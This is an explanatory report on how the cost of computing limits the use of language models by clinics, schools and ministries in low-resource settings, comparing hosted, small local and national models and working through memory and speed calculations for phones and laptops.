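# The cost of computing as a barrier to using language models in low-resource settings

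## What a language model costs and who is shut out

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It takes the words so far, calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Language models can answer questions, translate, summarise documents and sort messages into categories. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, runs on one. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and every answer from them takes computing time that somebody has to pay for. How much of these costs a clinic network, school system or ministry with little money has to pay depends on which parts of the work it needs to do itself.

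A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that the program multiplies and adds to make each prediction. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Here, a small model has fewer than two billion parameters unless a larger limit is given, though other authors set the limit anywhere up to ten billion. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token.

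Training is the computation that sets the model's parameters. The developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, trillions of tokens for the largest models, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. After that the parameters stay fixed. Inference is the computation the finished model does each time someone uses it. Both consist mostly of huge amounts of simple arithmetic, which most developers run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of these operations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of them.

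A finished model is in effect a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and its developer decides who gets the file. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes these from open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and the code, but a clinic that only wants to run a model doesn't need either. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and users reach it over a network.

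"Low-resource" can describe a setting that is short of money, hardware, electricity, connectivity or technical staff, or a language with little digital text to train on. The two often occur together, as in a rural clinic whose patients speak a language with almost no web pages. But Welsh is a low-resource language spoken in a rich country, and a village school in Senegal that teaches in French is a low-resource setting using a language with plenty of digital text. Cheaper computing does not by itself help with the language problem. The World Bank notes that even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French.

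### Where the money goes

During training every parameter takes part in the calculation for every token of training text, so the work grows with the product of the two. During inference every parameter takes part again for each token that goes in or comes out. Over a model's life the computing bill has roughly this form:

computing cost ≈ (a × parameters × training tokens) + (b × parameters × tokens in use)

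Here *a* and *b* are the prices of the arithmetic for one parameter and one token. They depend on the chips, the price of electricity and how much of the time the machines are idle. Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those only the parameters in use count. A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore costs about a tenth as much to train on the same text and to run for each answer, which is the main economic reason to use small models.

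Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $100 million, a company that answers ten billion questions with the model spends one cent per question on training, while a ministry that answers a million spends $100 per question. Organizations with few users therefore have a strong reason to let someone else pay for training.

The formula leaves out the cost of a phone or computer, an internet connection, and electricity for both. Using a smaller model does not lower these costs, except that a model small enough to run on the device needs no connection.

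An organisation can find itself shut out in three ways:

- It cannot build a model, because it cannot pay for training.
- It cannot run a model, even when the file is free, because it has no machine with enough memory and speed or no reliable power.
- It cannot use a model that somebody else runs, because it has no connection, no accepted means of payment or no money for the fees.

Access to hosted models and the ability to run a model locally do not depend on each other. A university department in Nairobi with a fibre link and a credit card can use the best hosted models but cannot run them itself. A clinic with no signal cannot use hosted models, but it can run a one-billion-parameter model on a donated laptop.

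### Building a model

The World Bank puts the cost of training a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced available, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses a database kept by the research group Epoch AI to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date. As of July 2026, that record was also in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year, a pace that would have raised the cost more than fortyfold since 2023, rather than tenfold. The two sources measure different things, a trend across many models and the single costliest run, and the record may lag if developers publish too little about their biggest runs for anyone to estimate their cost. According to the dashboard, chip performance per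 dollar improves by 49% a year, too slowly to offset the fivefold yearly increase in the computing used for a frontier run.

The cost of the final training run also understates the cost of developing the model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the research computing costs that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public. They estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6% of about $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars and measure spending rather than the amount of computation, but final runs accounted for a minority of spending at all three.

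If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a newcomer who can read the published results should be able to skip much of that spending. Denain and Wu tested this idea as far as their data allowed. It predicts that a company behind the frontier will put a larger share of its spending into final training runs. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai does not, so the question remains open.

Cheap electricity would not remove the cost barrier to developing frontier models. A 2024 Epoch AI study attributed 47–67% of the development cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. A country with abundant hydroelectricity can be a good site for a data centre, but it would save only a small share of the total cost.

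The machines behind these runs cost far more than any single run. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to the same page. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about the same amount on everything in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training.

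Spending by the big American cloud companies gives the scale. The World Bank projects that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together lay out $775 billion on capital equipment in 2026, and sets this beside the 2025 national income of whole countries:

| | US$ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 1,446 |
| **Five US cloud companies, capital spending** | **775** |
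| Argentina | 681 |
| Viet Nam | 494 |
| Bangladesh | 458 |
| South Africa | 427 |
| Pakistan | 408 |

The projection has held up. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own guidance at the end of October and gets $720–740 billion without Oracle. In the third quarter alone the four companies spent over $210 billion, about half of what South Africa's economy produces in a year. The comparison shows little beyond scale, because gross domestic product measures a year's output, not money available to spend on chips. Some of the companies' spending also goes to equipment for ordinary cloud services. Still, no ministry of health is going to compete at this level of spending.

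Whether that matters depends on what the builders let others use. The World Bank argues that adopting and adapting existing models costs far less than building them, because the leading firms have already made the investment and one more user adds little cost. Open-weight models strengthen the argument, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best of them only about four months behind the best closed models in the first half of 2026.

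The World Bank worries that the supply of open models may not last. By its figures, the open share of newly released notable models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, and Meta, once the best-known supplier of open weights, released its recent Muse Spark as a closed model. Today's open models will remain usable, because a developer cannot easily take back files that people have already downloaded. But they will become outdated, which matters more for detecting fraud than for tasks such as sorting patients' messages by topic. Most of the organisations considered here seem able to manage without building their own models, provided somebody keeps releasing open ones.

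### Running a model

Running a model takes a machine that can hold its parameters in memory. By the World Bank's rounded figures, a model of up to 10 billion parameters needs 2 to 20 gigabytes and fits on a laptop or phone, one of 10 to 100 billion needs a server, and anything larger needs a data centre. The strongest open-weight models are in the largest group. They are free to download but of little use without GPUs, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for these GPUs still exceeds supply.

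Most of these machines are in rich countries. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), high-income countries have 77% of the world's capacity in colocation data centres, which rent space to many customers. Upper-middle-income countries have 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. High-income countries also have 97% of the capacity of the 500 fastest listed supercomputers. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's people but 1% of that capacity. Neither measure counts AI chips directly. The supercomputer list omits many of the private clusters on which companies train models, so the true distribution is probably more unequal. Quartz reports, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, that the United States has 5,427 data centres, Germany and the United Kingdom around 525 each,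 and China 449.

*Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 35 supercomputers in 11 African countries, most of them designed for older kinds of scientific work such as weather forecasting. Morocco's Toubkal, the only African machine in the November 2024 world ranking of supercomputers, delivered 3.15 petaflops when new (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) and perhaps 60 after two upgrades. A single eight-GPU Nvidia server launched in 2024 delivers 72 to 144 petaflops. This comparison overstates the server's advantage somewhat, because makers of AI servers quote speeds for low-precision arithmetic, which is faster than the high-precision arithmetic used in supercomputer rankings, but even with a generous correction Toubkal is equivalent to only a handful of these servers.

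Manouan and colleagues place most of Africa in the "compute desert", meaning countries where public cloud computing is scarcely available. Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, plans to install up to 12,000 GPUs in several countries, including South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya, at a cost of about $720 million. If each were as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the whole network would have under 1% of the computing power of the largest known AI data centre, which Epoch AI rates as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

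The claim that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs is often repeated in this debate. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post on the website of the United Nations Development Programme. Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes shared GPU clusters in Africa, and Lee founded Zindi, a network of African data scientists. They analysed usage among 11,000 Zindi members. About 1% had GPUs on their own premises, 4% paid for them in the cloud, and 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, which offers limited free access to GPUs. The 5% therefore comes from one network, whose members are probably better connected than most, and the post does not explain its method.

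Tsado and Lee's split between those with and without GPUs can serve as a rough indication, but their estimates of how little a small budget buys are too unreliable even for that. They write that $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an Nvidia A100, or about $17 an hour, and elsewhere that $5,000 buys five hours a day, or $33 an hour. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3 an hour for a newer chip in their own calculations. Tsado and Lee may have had servers with several GPUs in mind.

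*Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research institutions in March and April 2026, asking them to rate themselves on a scale from 0 to 3. The survey recruited through mailing lists and LinkedIn and kept 67 of 118 responses. The average score was 1.20, or 40.1% readiness, with GPUs among the weakest areas. Respondents also reported import restrictions, slow tenders, and too few people who could manage a GPU system. The scores are self-reported and the sample is not representative, so the percentage means little by itself. The reported obstacles are more useful because they explain how a donated machine can end up idle. Unreliable power is another obstacle. Manouan and colleagues cite polling by the research network Afrobarometer in which less than half of Africans had a reliable grid supply.

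### Using a model that somebody else runs

A hosted model removes the need for a GPU, and the price per token has fallen so steeply since 2022 that the fee is seldom the main obstacle to light use. But users still need an internet connection, and the World Bank counts about 2.2 billion people in developing countries who are offline. Lack of mobile coverage explains only a small part of this. In its 2025 report, the World Bank found that mobile networks covered more than 98% of the world's population, while only about a quarter of people in low-income countries were online. Cost explains more. In 2024, a fixed broadband plan with five gigabytes of data cost 29% of monthly income in low-income countries and less than 3% in high-income and upper-middle-income ones.

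Paying the provider can also be difficult. Cloud companies expect an international bank card, and Manouan and colleagues cite World Bank data showing that 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. Far more people use mobile money, but the large platforms barely accept it. Prices are in dollars, so a fall in the naira or the cedi raises the bill for Nigerian or Ghanaian customers. These barriers apply equally to renting a GPU, and they affect students and small firms most, while a ministry can usually arrange an invoice. Manouan and colleagues also stress delay, with median round trips of 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa to the big cloud providers, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. The difference is barely noticeable for a typed question but matters more in spoken conversation.

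Use of language models is spread much more widely than the machines that run them, though little of it is in low-income countries. The web summary of the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) attributes more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 to middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. Much of that comes from their large populations. The average internet user in a middle-income country visited ChatGPT fewer than 0.4 times in March 2024, compared with nearly three times in a high-income country. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the traffic.

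Missing connections explain only part of that last figure. Low-income countries have about 8% of the world's people, but only a quarter of them are online, against 68% worldwide, so by a rough calculation these countries have about 3% of the world's internet users. Lack of connectivity therefore lowers their expected share from 8% to 3%. Laying more cable would not close the remaining gap, between 3% and under 1%, which comes from something else, whether payment, language, slow or costly data, or not knowing that the service exists.

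The traffic counts record visits to only one company's service, so they miss people who reach a model in other ways. The World Bank describes Ask Viamo Anything, a service that answers spoken questions over an ordinary telephone call. It uses a large model in the cloud, but callers need neither a smartphone nor an internet connection because the operator provides the connection and pays the bill. An offline farmer or patient can therefore use a hosted model if an organisation with an internet connection can pay for it.

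## Why small models are proposed, and the alternatives

Advisers recommend four approaches to planners with little money. One is to answer calls with a large hosted model, as Ask Viamo Anything does. Another is to run small models on the organisation's own machines. A third is for governments to build public computing centres and train national models. The fourth, recommended by people who think computing is not the main obstacle, is to spend the money on skills, data and electricity first. These approaches overlap, and the World Bank supports some part of each.

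### Small models on local machines

Small models are proposed because they can run on a cheap machine in the clinic. They then work without a connection, patients' messages stay in the building, and no provider can raise the price or withdraw the service.

Lelapa AI, a South African company that builds language tools for African languages, stresses price and offline use. *The AI Industry Has a Compute Problem* (Shikwambane, 2026) describes its InkubaLM, a model of about 0.4 billion parameters that runs on laptops and local servers. It translates, answers questions and judges whether a text is positive or negative. *The Future of AI Is Resource-Efficient and We're Building It* (Shikwambane, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Pelonomi Moiloa, on competitors who "build large systems first and then shrink them". Lelapa also shrank InkubaLM, through a competition in which more than 490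 data scientists took part and some cut the model's size by up to 75%. Shikwambane reports that the model kept its ability, but gives no test scores from before and after.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, makes a broader argument for using small models in agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. An agent mostly uses its model for the same few narrow jobs, such as choosing which tool to call or filling in a form, so most of a large model's range goes unused. The answers must also be in one fixed format for other code to read them. A small model can learn that format in a few hours on a GPU through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. According to the paper, serving a model of 7 billion parameters is also 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one of 70 to 175 billion.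 That saving is roughly what the difference in size predicts, so the dispute is mainly about whether small models are capable enough.

The NVIDIA researchers mostly compare the abilities of small models with those of older or somewhat larger ones. For example, they write that the SmolLM2 models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, match 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. These comparisons with old models don't answer the main objection, which the researchers acknowledge, that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. But a clinic that sorts messages by topic only needs a model that sorts well enough, and the size required has fallen quickly. By the World Bank's figures, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. Even the later figure is nearly twice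 the two-billion limit used here. The NVIDIA researchers use a looser limit, counting as small any model that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025, that meant most models under 10 billion parameters.

Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, tested small models on AppWorld, a set of tasks for an agent to complete across phone apps. Models under two billion parameters completed none of the tasks when they had to plan and carry out every step. The researchers then had a large cloud model write a program for each task. The program ran on the user's device and used a small local model only to answer narrow questions. When answers had a short, fixed form, a 2-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as a 9-billion-parameter model 91.6% of the time.

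With the strongest planner in the study, this arrangement completed 61.3% of the standard errands, compared with 45.8% when the program had no local model to query. The same planner completed 81.0% when it ran the whole errand in the cloud and read the user's data as it went. The result supports the NVIDIA researchers' case for using small models on narrow questions and mixed systems on harder work. It does not support using a small model alone for a task with many steps. The mixed arrangement keeps the user's data on the device, but it still needs a connection to fetch the program.

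Small models may also need less training text, which matters for languages that have little. *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* (Tanner and Kerry, 2025) cites studies in which models adapted from AfriBERTa, a small model for 11 African languages, did better than larger models at sentiment analysis. It adds that a lack of text and money still holds this work back.

The World Bank acknowledges that applications built on small models are less capable, especially on complex or open-ended tasks, and fail more often in unfamiliar conditions. Whoever installs a local model also has to maintain it, and a clinic network may not have the staff to do so. The World Bank expects a hosted model to be cheaper when use is light and an organisation's own model to become cheaper as volume grows. The later comparison of ways to pay gives figures for this.

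Offline use on a phone also requires a suitable phone. ICTworks, a website about technology in development work, reports that 24% of people in Africa owned a smartphone in 2024. The median entry-level handset in sub-Saharan Africa cost $39, about 26% of monthly income per person. ICTworks still favours running models on phones, and calculates that Canada's $2 billion plan for public AI computing would pay for 50 million handsets at $40 each. But the phones it says can run models with 7 billion parameters are mid-range ones, not $40 ones. Offline models therefore look more practical for a health service that issues phones to its staff than for one that relies on patients' own phones.

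### Large models reached from cheap phones

The World Bank defines "small AI" as AI built to work where power, connections and devices are scarce. The term covers models with few parameters, models that do only one narrow task, and also large cloud models that people reach by call or text.

The World Bank's five main examples under this label vary widely. Nuru diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf, and Cough Against TB screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough. Both run offline on a phone, but neither is a language model. PROMPTS answers mothers' questions in Swahili using a smaller language model on a server, which users reach by text message. Rori, a mathematics tutor, and Ask Viamo Anything rely on large models in the cloud. None of the five runs a language model on the user's phone, so their successes provide little evidence about whether a small language model can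 do the job there.

The strongest argument for cloud models is that many organisations share one provider's machines. No clinic pays for a GPU that sits idle overnight, and every user gets a better model than would fit on a phone. Cloud models have also become cheaper. The World Bank reports that a million tokens from a model at the level of the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later.

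A developer can also add local knowledge without changing the model through retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches local documents for passages relevant to the user's question, then sends the question and the passages to the model. The city of Buenos Aires used this method to help its WhatsApp chatbot, Boti, guide residents through more than 1,300 government procedures.

An organisation that uses a hosted model, however, depends on an internet connection and on the provider. The World Bank describes a trial of an eye-screening tool in which uploads took seconds in the laboratory but more than a minute in clinics. One clinic lost its connection for two hours in a day.

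Dependence on a provider became a practical concern in June 2026, when a US government order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, but its other models kept running (Anthropic, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

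Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, treats the episode as a warning. Vota calls access that a foreign regulator can revoke "a subscription with a kill switch" and argues that nobody in Washington can switch off a model that a health worker has already downloaded. Vota also notes that US law can compel American companies to disclose data wherever their servers are.

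The interruption lasted 19 days and began three days after Fable 5 came out, so few clinics can have depended on the model. Services using Anthropic's other models would not have been affected. The episode shows that a government can cut off a model overnight, but it is little guide to how often that will happen or how much harm it will do. A service can reduce the risk by keeping a tested substitute ready, preferably from another company. It can also choose an open-weight model that several companies host, which lets it change provider without changing model, though neither precaution helps when the network fails.

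### Public computing and national models

Some governments want to own more of the AI supply chain. The World Bank reports that India's national AI programme gave the company Sarvam AI the use of more than 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. In February 2026 Sarvam released models of 30 and 105 billion parameters, trained entirely in India. Running the chips for the full six months would cost roughly $26 million to $52 million at the $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip that Denain and Wu assume.

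Continuing the training of an existing model is cheaper than training one from scratch. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinated nearly 200 specialists from 15 countries, who built Latam-GPT this way from Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Developers in Southeast Asia released 35 models for the region's languages between 2020 and 2024.

One argument for such projects is that a model for a language whose speakers have little money may never repay its developer, so a private company has no reason to build it. Another is control over data. Tanner and Kerry describe how Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, turned down an American translation company's offer of $45 an hour for work on its recordings, because it held that Māori people should benefit from their own language. The station now licenses its data on terms meant to ensure that they do.

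Critics answer that owning a data centre costs a country more than it is worth. The World Bank argues that the country still has to buy foreign chips and may pay more for electricity. A national system also loses the savings from sharing costs with users worldwide. Vota calls the pursuit of a national supercomputer mostly a way to sell Nvidia chips. Idle time adds to the cost. If a GPU costs $2 an hour whether or not anyone uses it, and researchers use it a quarter of the time, each hour of use costs $8. Idle time raises costs for private companies too, but a large cloud provider can fill its machines with customers from many countries.

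The World Bank recommends a compromise in which neighbouring countries share computing centres and use them to adapt open-weight models. Sharing divides the cost and should keep the machines busier, but it also slows decisions and makes each country somewhat dependent on its neighbours. A single clinic network mainly has to decide whether to use an existing centre, rather than whether to build one.

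### Skills, data and electricity first

In a press release for the World Bank's 2026 report, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI (World Bank, 2026). The report's surveys found other obstacles. Among formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, the two main reasons for not using AI were lack of knowledge and cost. Governments of 24 low-income and lower-middle-income economies named skills and connectivity as the main obstacles in public-facing services, and data quality and availability as the main obstacle in back offices.

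These surveys are weaker evidence about computing than they seem. Neither list of answers that the World Bank presents includes computing power. A firm put off by its price would have had to choose "too expensive", and a ministry "budget constraints". Organisations that have never run an AI service may also not know what it costs.

Individual projects show more clearly that computing is not the only barrier. In the eye-screening trial, the tool rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took because the light in the clinics differed from that in its training images, a problem that a better chip would not have solved. In Kenya, an AI adviser on WhatsApp helped only small businesses that were already doing well and could choose and apply good advice. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, so a written chatbot would be of little use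 to most of them, whatever it cost.

Still, the other obstacles are connected to computing. A model that runs offline avoids the problem of a bad connection, and a hosted model that answers by voice can serve callers who cannot read. The World Bank describes how solving one bottleneck exposes the next. Computing may therefore be the first obstacle for one organisation and the fifth for another. A university laboratory that wants to train models meets the shortage of GPUs at once, as Korir and colleagues' survey suggests, while a clinic with no electricity faces that problem first.

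### Whether open-weight models will keep coming

Local models, national models adapted from foreign ones and hosted open models all depend on somebody continuing to publish weights. The World Bank worries that companies will stop, based on figures in which the open share of notable new models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. The yearly figures are less steady than that suggests. The share was only 24% in 2018, and it rose from 45% in 2022 to 50% in 2023 before falling to 39% in 2024. The number of open models can also grow while their share falls, if the total grows enough.

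Events have since weakened the World Bank's main example, Meta's turn to closed models. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that in October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, three days after releasing a closed model called Muse Wonder. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against one. It also finds that either an open or a closed model is adequate for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours.

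The gap between open and closed models has stayed small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Lorica (2026), in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, argues that open models need only be good enough, and expects them to displace closed ones much as the free operating system Linux displaced Solaris. Lorica admits a bias towards open source, and Mozilla has long been committed to it.

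Pessimists about the supply of open models look at who pays for them. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, expects Nvidia's generous funding of open models to dry up after the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia still has a reason to support them, since it would rather sell chips to many customers than to a few large companies that might design their own. Supply is also concentrated by country. In a timeline of important open-weight releases in Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), nine of the ten entries since January 2025 come from Chinese companies. A ministry that chooses open weights to avoid depending on American firms may therefore depend on decisions made in China for its next model.

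Most of this dispute concerns very large models. Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Patience, but it is far too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop. Small models cost less to produce, so more organisations can afford to give them away. But Tanner and Kerry explain that developers train many small models on the output of large ones, a method called distillation. If the supply of large open models shrank, the small ones would probably improve more slowly.

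### What each view predicts

Few of the people who hold these views state predictions this plainly, but their arguments need them to be true.

| View | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small local models | After fine-tuning, models under two billion parameters come close to large ones on narrow tasks, and owning the machine costs less than fees at volumes a clinic network reaches | A wide gap in accuracy on the service's own messages, or a break-even volume far above its use |
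| Large models reached from cheap phones | Fees stay a small part of the service's budget, and large models keep a clear lead in local languages | Frequent interruptions, or fees that outgrow the cost of staff and telephone calls |
| Public computing and national models | Regional models do clearly better than global ones in local languages, and the shared machines stay busy | Global open-weight models that do as well after cheap adaptation, or machines that stand idle |
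| Other obstacles first | Cheaper computing barely changes use, and projects with free models still fail for want of staff, data or power | Services that spread quickly once the price of computing falls, with nothing else changed |

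## Finding a model that fits the available machines

A local model is usable only if it fits in the machine's memory and answers quickly enough for the user. Two short calculations are usually enough to check this before buying or downloading anything. Memory here means RAM, which holds the data the processor is working on, not storage, which holds files and photographs. Shops often advertise cheap phones by their storage, so a "64 GB" phone may have only 3 or 4 GB of memory.

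### How much memory a model takes

Computers store numbers in bits. Eight bits make a byte and a billion bytes make a gigabyte (GB), so

memory for the parameters, in GB = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish a model's parameters at 16 bits each, so every billion parameters take up 2 GB. Quantisation means storing them with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy, and 4 bits is a common choice for small machines.

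At exactly 4 bits each, a billion parameters would take 0.5 GB, but real files are larger. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 1.23 billion parameters despite its name. The common 4-bit formats also keep some parameters at higher precision and add the scaling factors needed to read the rest, which brings the average to about 5 bits per parameter. The file therefore takes 1.23 × 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.8 GB. *LLMersion* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a language tutor that runs on a home laptop, gives a matching range of 0.8 to 2 GB for quantised models of one to three billion parameters.

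The parameters are not the whole load. A model works through its calculation in successive stages called layers, and for every token of the conversation so far the program keeps two lists of numbers per layer, so that it need not recalculate the whole conversation each time it adds a token. This working memory grows with the length of the conversation:

working memory = tokens × layers × 2 × numbers per list × bytes per number

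Llama 3.2 1B stores two lists of 512 numbers for each token in each of its 16 layers, usually at 2 bytes per number. This takes about 33,000 bytes per token, or 0.13 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens (some 3,000 English words). At the longest conversation the model accepts, about 128,000 tokens, the lists would take more than 4 GB, five times as much as the model itself. A program that feeds long documents to a small model can therefore run out of memory on a machine that handles short questions without trouble. Most programs let the installer limit the conversation length.

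As a rough rule, half of a machine's memory is available for a model, because the operating system and other apps need the rest. A phone with 4 GB therefore has about 2 GB available, enough for Llama 3.2 1B with a long conversation. A phone with 2 GB has about 1 GB available, which is barely enough for the same model. A smaller model such as Lelapa AI's InkubaLM would be a better choice for that phone, since its 0.4 billion parameters would take about 0.25 GB in the same format.

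Getting the file onto the phone can also cost money. By the World Bank figure given earlier, a five-gigabyte broadband plan cost 29% of monthly income in low-income countries, so downloading 0.8 GB uses data worth nearly 5% of a month's income. Copying the file from a memory card at the clinic costs nothing.

### How fast it can answer

To produce one token, the processor needs every parameter, and it has to fetch them all from memory. The rate at which a machine can do this is its memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second. That gives a ceiling on speed:

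tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in GB

*Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu et al., 2026), a survey of 232 papers on language models for many languages and small devices, gives memory bandwidths of 26 to 63 GB per second for phones. At those speeds, a 0.8 GB model can write at most about 33 to 79 tokens a second.

Arithmetic is seldom the limit at this stage, because a phone's graphics chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The same survey puts the peak speed of these chips at 2 to 6.5 trillion operations a second. Llama 3.2 1B needs roughly 2.5 billion operations per token, so even the slowest chip could in principle generate 800 tokens a second if memory supplied data fast enough.

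The speed of reading the question depends instead on how fast the chip does arithmetic, because the program can fetch the parameters once and apply them to many tokens together. With 4,000 tokens of clinic guidelines attached to a question, the slowest of those chips would take at least 5 seconds to produce the first word of an answer with the one-billion-parameter model, and at least 32 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model. Services that retrieve local documents can reduce this delay by keeping the passages short.

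The two rules give the following for Llama models of four sizes, all stored in a 4-bit format:

| Parameters | Memory for parameters | Working memory, 4,000 tokens | Speed ceiling at 26–63 GB/s | Smallest sensible machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 0.8 GB | 0.1 GB | 33–79 tokens/s | Phone with 3 GB |
| 3 billion | 2.0 GB | 0.5 GB | 13–32 tokens/s | Phone with 6 GB, laptop with 8 GB |
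| 8 billion | 5.0 GB | 0.5 GB | 5–13 tokens/s | Laptop with 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 44 GB | 1.3 GB | 0.6–1.4 tokens/s | Server with a data-centre GPU |

The speeds in the last row are hypothetical for a phone, since no phone could hold the model.

Laptops often run models no faster than phones do. A DDR4-3200 memory module, common in recent laptops, delivers 8 bytes 3.2 billion times a second, or about 26 GB per second. Two modules together deliver 51 GB per second. Many cheap laptops ship with one module and an empty slot, so adding a second can double the speed of a local model. The Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, has a memory bandwidth of about 17 GB per second, which limits the one-billion-parameter model to about 21 tokens a second. A desktop with 64 GB of ordinary memory can hold the 70-billion-parameter model but would generate about one token a second.

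Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory and can read about 3,350 GB per second from it. It could write 76 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model, about as many as a good phone could at best with a model one-sixtieth the size. It can also answer many people at once, because each read of the model from memory can serve all of them.

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the whole model still has to fit in memory, but only the parameters in use count towards its speed.

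*Bridging the Digital Divide* (Ghorbani and Fattahi, 2025), a paper on small models for teaching physics, puts the minimum speed for a usable conversation at about 10 tokens a second. Adults read English at roughly four words a second, or five to six tokens, so a model running at that speed writes English faster than they read it. Miranda and colleagues note that some languages need many more tokens for the same text. In a language that needs three times as many as English, 10 tokens a second is only about two and a half words a second, which may be slower than people read.

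The speed rule also gives the largest model a machine can run at a chosen speed. At 10 tokens a second and 5 bits per parameter, a phone with 26 GB per second of memory bandwidth can run a model of at most about 4 billion parameters. Real programs never reach the maximum speed, and planning cautiously for half of it lowers the limit to about 2 billion. The cheapest phones probably have slower memory than the survey's range. At 13 GB per second, the one-billion-parameter model has a maximum speed of 16 tokens a second and a realistic speed nearer 8. Given both memory and speed, a model of about one billion parameters suits an entry-level phone, and a better phone could perhaps run one of two billion.

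### Measurements on real machines

Ghorbani and Fattahi compared the memory use and speed of models of various sizes using the AI Phone Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results from phones. Memory use rose almost in a straight line with the number of parameters, as the memory rule predicts. Speed fell steeply as models grew, and above 4 billion parameters very few combinations of phone and model sustained 10 tokens a second. The paper labels these speed tests as 4-bit in one place and 8-bit in another. For phones with memory bandwidth of 26 to 63 GB per second, the rule for speed puts the 10-token limit between 4 and 10 billion parameters at 4 bits and between 2.6 and 6.3 billion at 8 bits. The measured limit of about 4 billion is compatible with both ranges, which is encouraging, but it is too coarse to show how far real phones fall short of their predicted maximum speeds. The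 leaderboard also probably underrepresents the cheapest phones, because people who benchmark language models on their phones are unlikely to own them.

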